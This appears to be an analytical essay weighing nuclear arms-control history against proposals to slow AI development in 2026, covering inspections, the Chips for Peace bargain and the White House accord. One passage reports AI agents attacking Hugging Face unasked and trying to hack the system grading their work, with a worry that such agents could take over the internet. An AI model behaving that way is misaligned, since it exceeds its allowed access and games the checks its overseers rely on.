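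A model that always gave the right word a one-in-ten chance would have a perplexity of 10, and models that predict text better score lower. The measure is simple, and a company could calculate it without revealing how its model works. But companies also train models by rewarding them for completing tasks, which can make a model much better at hacking or research without improving its predictions of ordinary text. Nuclear plant inspectors had an easier quantity to measure, because a bomb needs a roughly known amount of plutonium.

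AI companies may accept more inspection than nuclear firms did, however. West Germany and Japan fought to confine inspectors to a few strategic points to protect their industrial secrets. Anthropic has committed to giving outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so they can check its training processes as well as its finished models. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Vaynman and Volpe expect fear of spying to block agreements about widely used technologies, and Anthropic's commitment is some evidence against that view. But Anthropic isn't admitting inspectors from a rival power, and it could withdraw the offer.

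### Whether people have seen the harm

American bombs had destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki before anyone began negotiating over nuclear control, and fallout contaminated a Japanese fishing crew nine years before the test ban. Nothing comparable has happened with AI. An attack by a large group of OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, persuaded Amodei to call for a slowdown. Nobody had asked the agents to attack it, and they also tried to hack the system that graded their work. He admitted that the incident was "easy to dismiss" because it hurt no one and did little economic damage. He worries that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with the same tendencies could take over the entire internet.

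A limit on AI therefore has to rest on a forecast of harm as well as a forecast of gain, and voters can already see some of the gain. This lowers $S$ for anyone who doubts the forecast. A company's own warnings may not change that. Basu notes that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and investors still bought the shares.

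The closest nuclear parallel is the period before the bomb existed. After fission was discovered in 1938, physicists knew that an atomic weapon might be possible, and Leo Szilard tried to persuade his colleagues to keep their research secret. Hatz describes two studies of this period. Katja Grace's, from 2015, found that Szilard's efforts had at best limited or ambiguous success. Toby Ord's, from 2022, is more pessimistic, partly because Soviet spies got through even the Manhattan Project's security. This attempt at restraint, based only on a forecast, did badly, but it relied on wartime secrecy among scientists rather than an agreement between governments.

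Visible harm was not enough either, since international control failed in the year after Hiroshima. In work that Hatz also reviews, Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at the think tank RAND, and his colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. They think a broad agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers reach a similar understanding. On this account, a disaster matters less than a shared belief that unlimited competition is dangerous for everyone. Evidence short of a disaster could produce that belief, but no nuclear case shows this happening.

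### AI as a general-purpose technology

Critics of the nuclear comparison often say that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, and that governments can't restrain it the way they restrain a weapon. The AI Frontiers commentators add that AI's strategic value is continuous. Having even one old atomic bomb greatly changes a country's position, whereas having an old AI model gives it little advantage over its neighbours. They also argue that export controls on advanced chips only delay Chinese companies, which have strong economic reasons to catch up.

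Both points are largely right, but their effect on $G$ is less obvious. If AI's value rises gradually with capability, a limit on only the most capable models preserves the value of the weaker ones. A hospital could keep using last year's model and would give up only the added value of the next one. That added value may still be large if the next model can do research that the older one can't.

The commentators prefer bodies modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization to an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). These examples also count against the uniqueness claim, because drug companies and airlines make a lot of money and still wait for regulators to approve their products. So one can reject the nuclear comparison entirely and still think that governments can restrain a profitable technology.

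Hatz replies that several uses of the comparison don't depend on a close similarity. Some of the works she reviewed borrow concepts from nuclear strategy, such as deterrence, to describe a rivalry over AI more precisely. Others use nuclear history to make radical proposals easier to discuss, since great powers seriously considered international ownership after 1945. Still others draw warnings from it, for example that rivals will reject a plan that locks in one country's lead, as the Soviet Union rejected Baruch's.

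Her defence works for policy ideas, which someone can adapt or discard. It helps less in judging whether a large expected gain prevents agreement, because that requires a case in which the expected gain was large and governments agreed anyway. The expected gains in the nuclear cases were smaller than those from AI on any forecast near Amodei's.

### Copies of the nuclear bargain

Some proposals for AI copy Eisenhower's exchange of technology for restraint. Cullen O'Keefe's 2024 proposal, "Chips for Peace", would have a group of countries regulate their own most advanced AI, share the benefits widely, and together deny essential inputs such as advanced chips to countries that don't join. In 2023, Altman and others at OpenAI suggested an IAEA for AI, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has also pointed to the agency as a model.

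Under such a bargain AI's economic promise would help, because the more a country expects from AI, the more it values access and the larger $A$ becomes. It would also help that one Taiwanese company makes most of the best chips, using machines from a single Dutch company. But reports of large-scale smuggling suggest that countries outside the club would still get chips, and $A$ shrinks as soon as another supplier offers chips or downloadable models without conditions. The Soviet Union weakened American safeguards in the same way when it sold reactors without asking for inspections.

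A more basic problem is that the Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly restrained countries that didn't have the bomb. In AI, the countries that most need restraining are the leaders, above all the United States and China, and neither needs the other's help enough to give up much to get it. The limits that bound the nuclear leaders, such as the test bans and the later US–Soviet treaties on missiles, did not depend on an offer of technology. Chips for Peace partly meets this objection because it would require members to regulate their own companies, but a country leading the race would need a reason other than access to technology to agree to that.

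### Restraint on AI in 2026

In January Amodei called stopping or substantially slowing AI untenable. By September he was writing that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He still rejects a pause because he thinks authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and AI can be built safely. Only the second reason concerns the expected gain.

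Amodei's colleagues and competitors also moved towards restraint. The statement *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July, asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed it by the next day, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). In September Pachocki wrote that no company had solved the problem of controlling and monitoring AI well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in *Pacing consensus*, Sloan, 2026). Karpf reports that Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's September plan.

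| Date (2026) | Proposal | What it would do | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Staff statement | Prepare the means to slow AI | More than 1,200 signatures |
| September | Amodei's three steps | Put evaluators inside companies, then coordinate among democracies, then globally | Anthropic adopted the first step |
| September | White House accord | Internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards | Six companies signed |
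| November | Amodei's five principles | Set legal limits on using AI to improve AI, among other rules | Anthropic waits 14 days |
| November | OpenAI's capability limits | Require safeguards before each increase in capability | Proposal only |

Companies have carried out only the parts they could adopt alone. Anthropic's most expensive step was probably to postpone the start of pretraining, the long first stage of training, until at least January. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay "very substantial" and reports that more than 100 staff were moving to safety work. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. The delay is evidence that a large expected gain doesn't prevent all restraint, even at a company with new shareholders. However, it is short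 and voluntary, and Anthropic can end it at any time.

The US government has been less willing. On 29 September President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. He called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) explained in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The same day Trump promised not to "stifle" a technology that he expects to eclipse the Industrial Revolution. He was citing the size of the gain as a reason not to regulate, which is very close to the mechanism Amodei described in January. Trump's adviser David Sacks presented the accord as proof that the companies were taking responsibility, but Amodei, who signed it, called it only "a start".

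Other opponents mostly give different reasons. Critics of the July statement complained of regulatory capture and naivety about China, and asked why the companies didn't stop work themselves, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has opposed Amodei all year over China and freely downloadable models, according to Parekh. Nvidia sells the chips that both depend on, so its policy argument is hard to separate from its commercial interest, as was true of German industrialists in 1967. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a "chilly reception" for his proposals outside Anthropic. That is too strong, given OpenAI's proposal of the same day, but it may be accurate for Washington.

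The Institute for Progress, a think tank, takes a middle position. It supports some preparation, partly because a public backlash could otherwise lead to badly designed measures such as broad bans on new data centres, but it warns against slowing AI without good reason, given its potential benefits. Bechhoefer and Stein made almost the same argument in 1957, when they opposed delaying civilian atomic energy because they expected the world to need the power soon. Their forecast of a fuel shortage was much too alarming, so a technology's expected benefits can be a poor reason for haste even when serious people believe in them.

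Talks between the United States and China have produced less than the companies have proposed. During Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed this in November, along with the encouragement of further cooperation. A hotline requires neither country to give up any economic gain, so it is little evidence of what either would sacrifice. Amodei wants the United States to seek China's cooperation on safety while continuing to deny it advanced chips. Soviet negotiators faced a similar combination in 1946, when Washington offered them a share in atomic energy but meant to keep its bombs until the controls were working.

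Congress may be the next to set a binding limit on AI despite the expected gains. According to Parekh, Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. They will have Amodei's outline for a law to consider, though Trump would still have to sign any bill.
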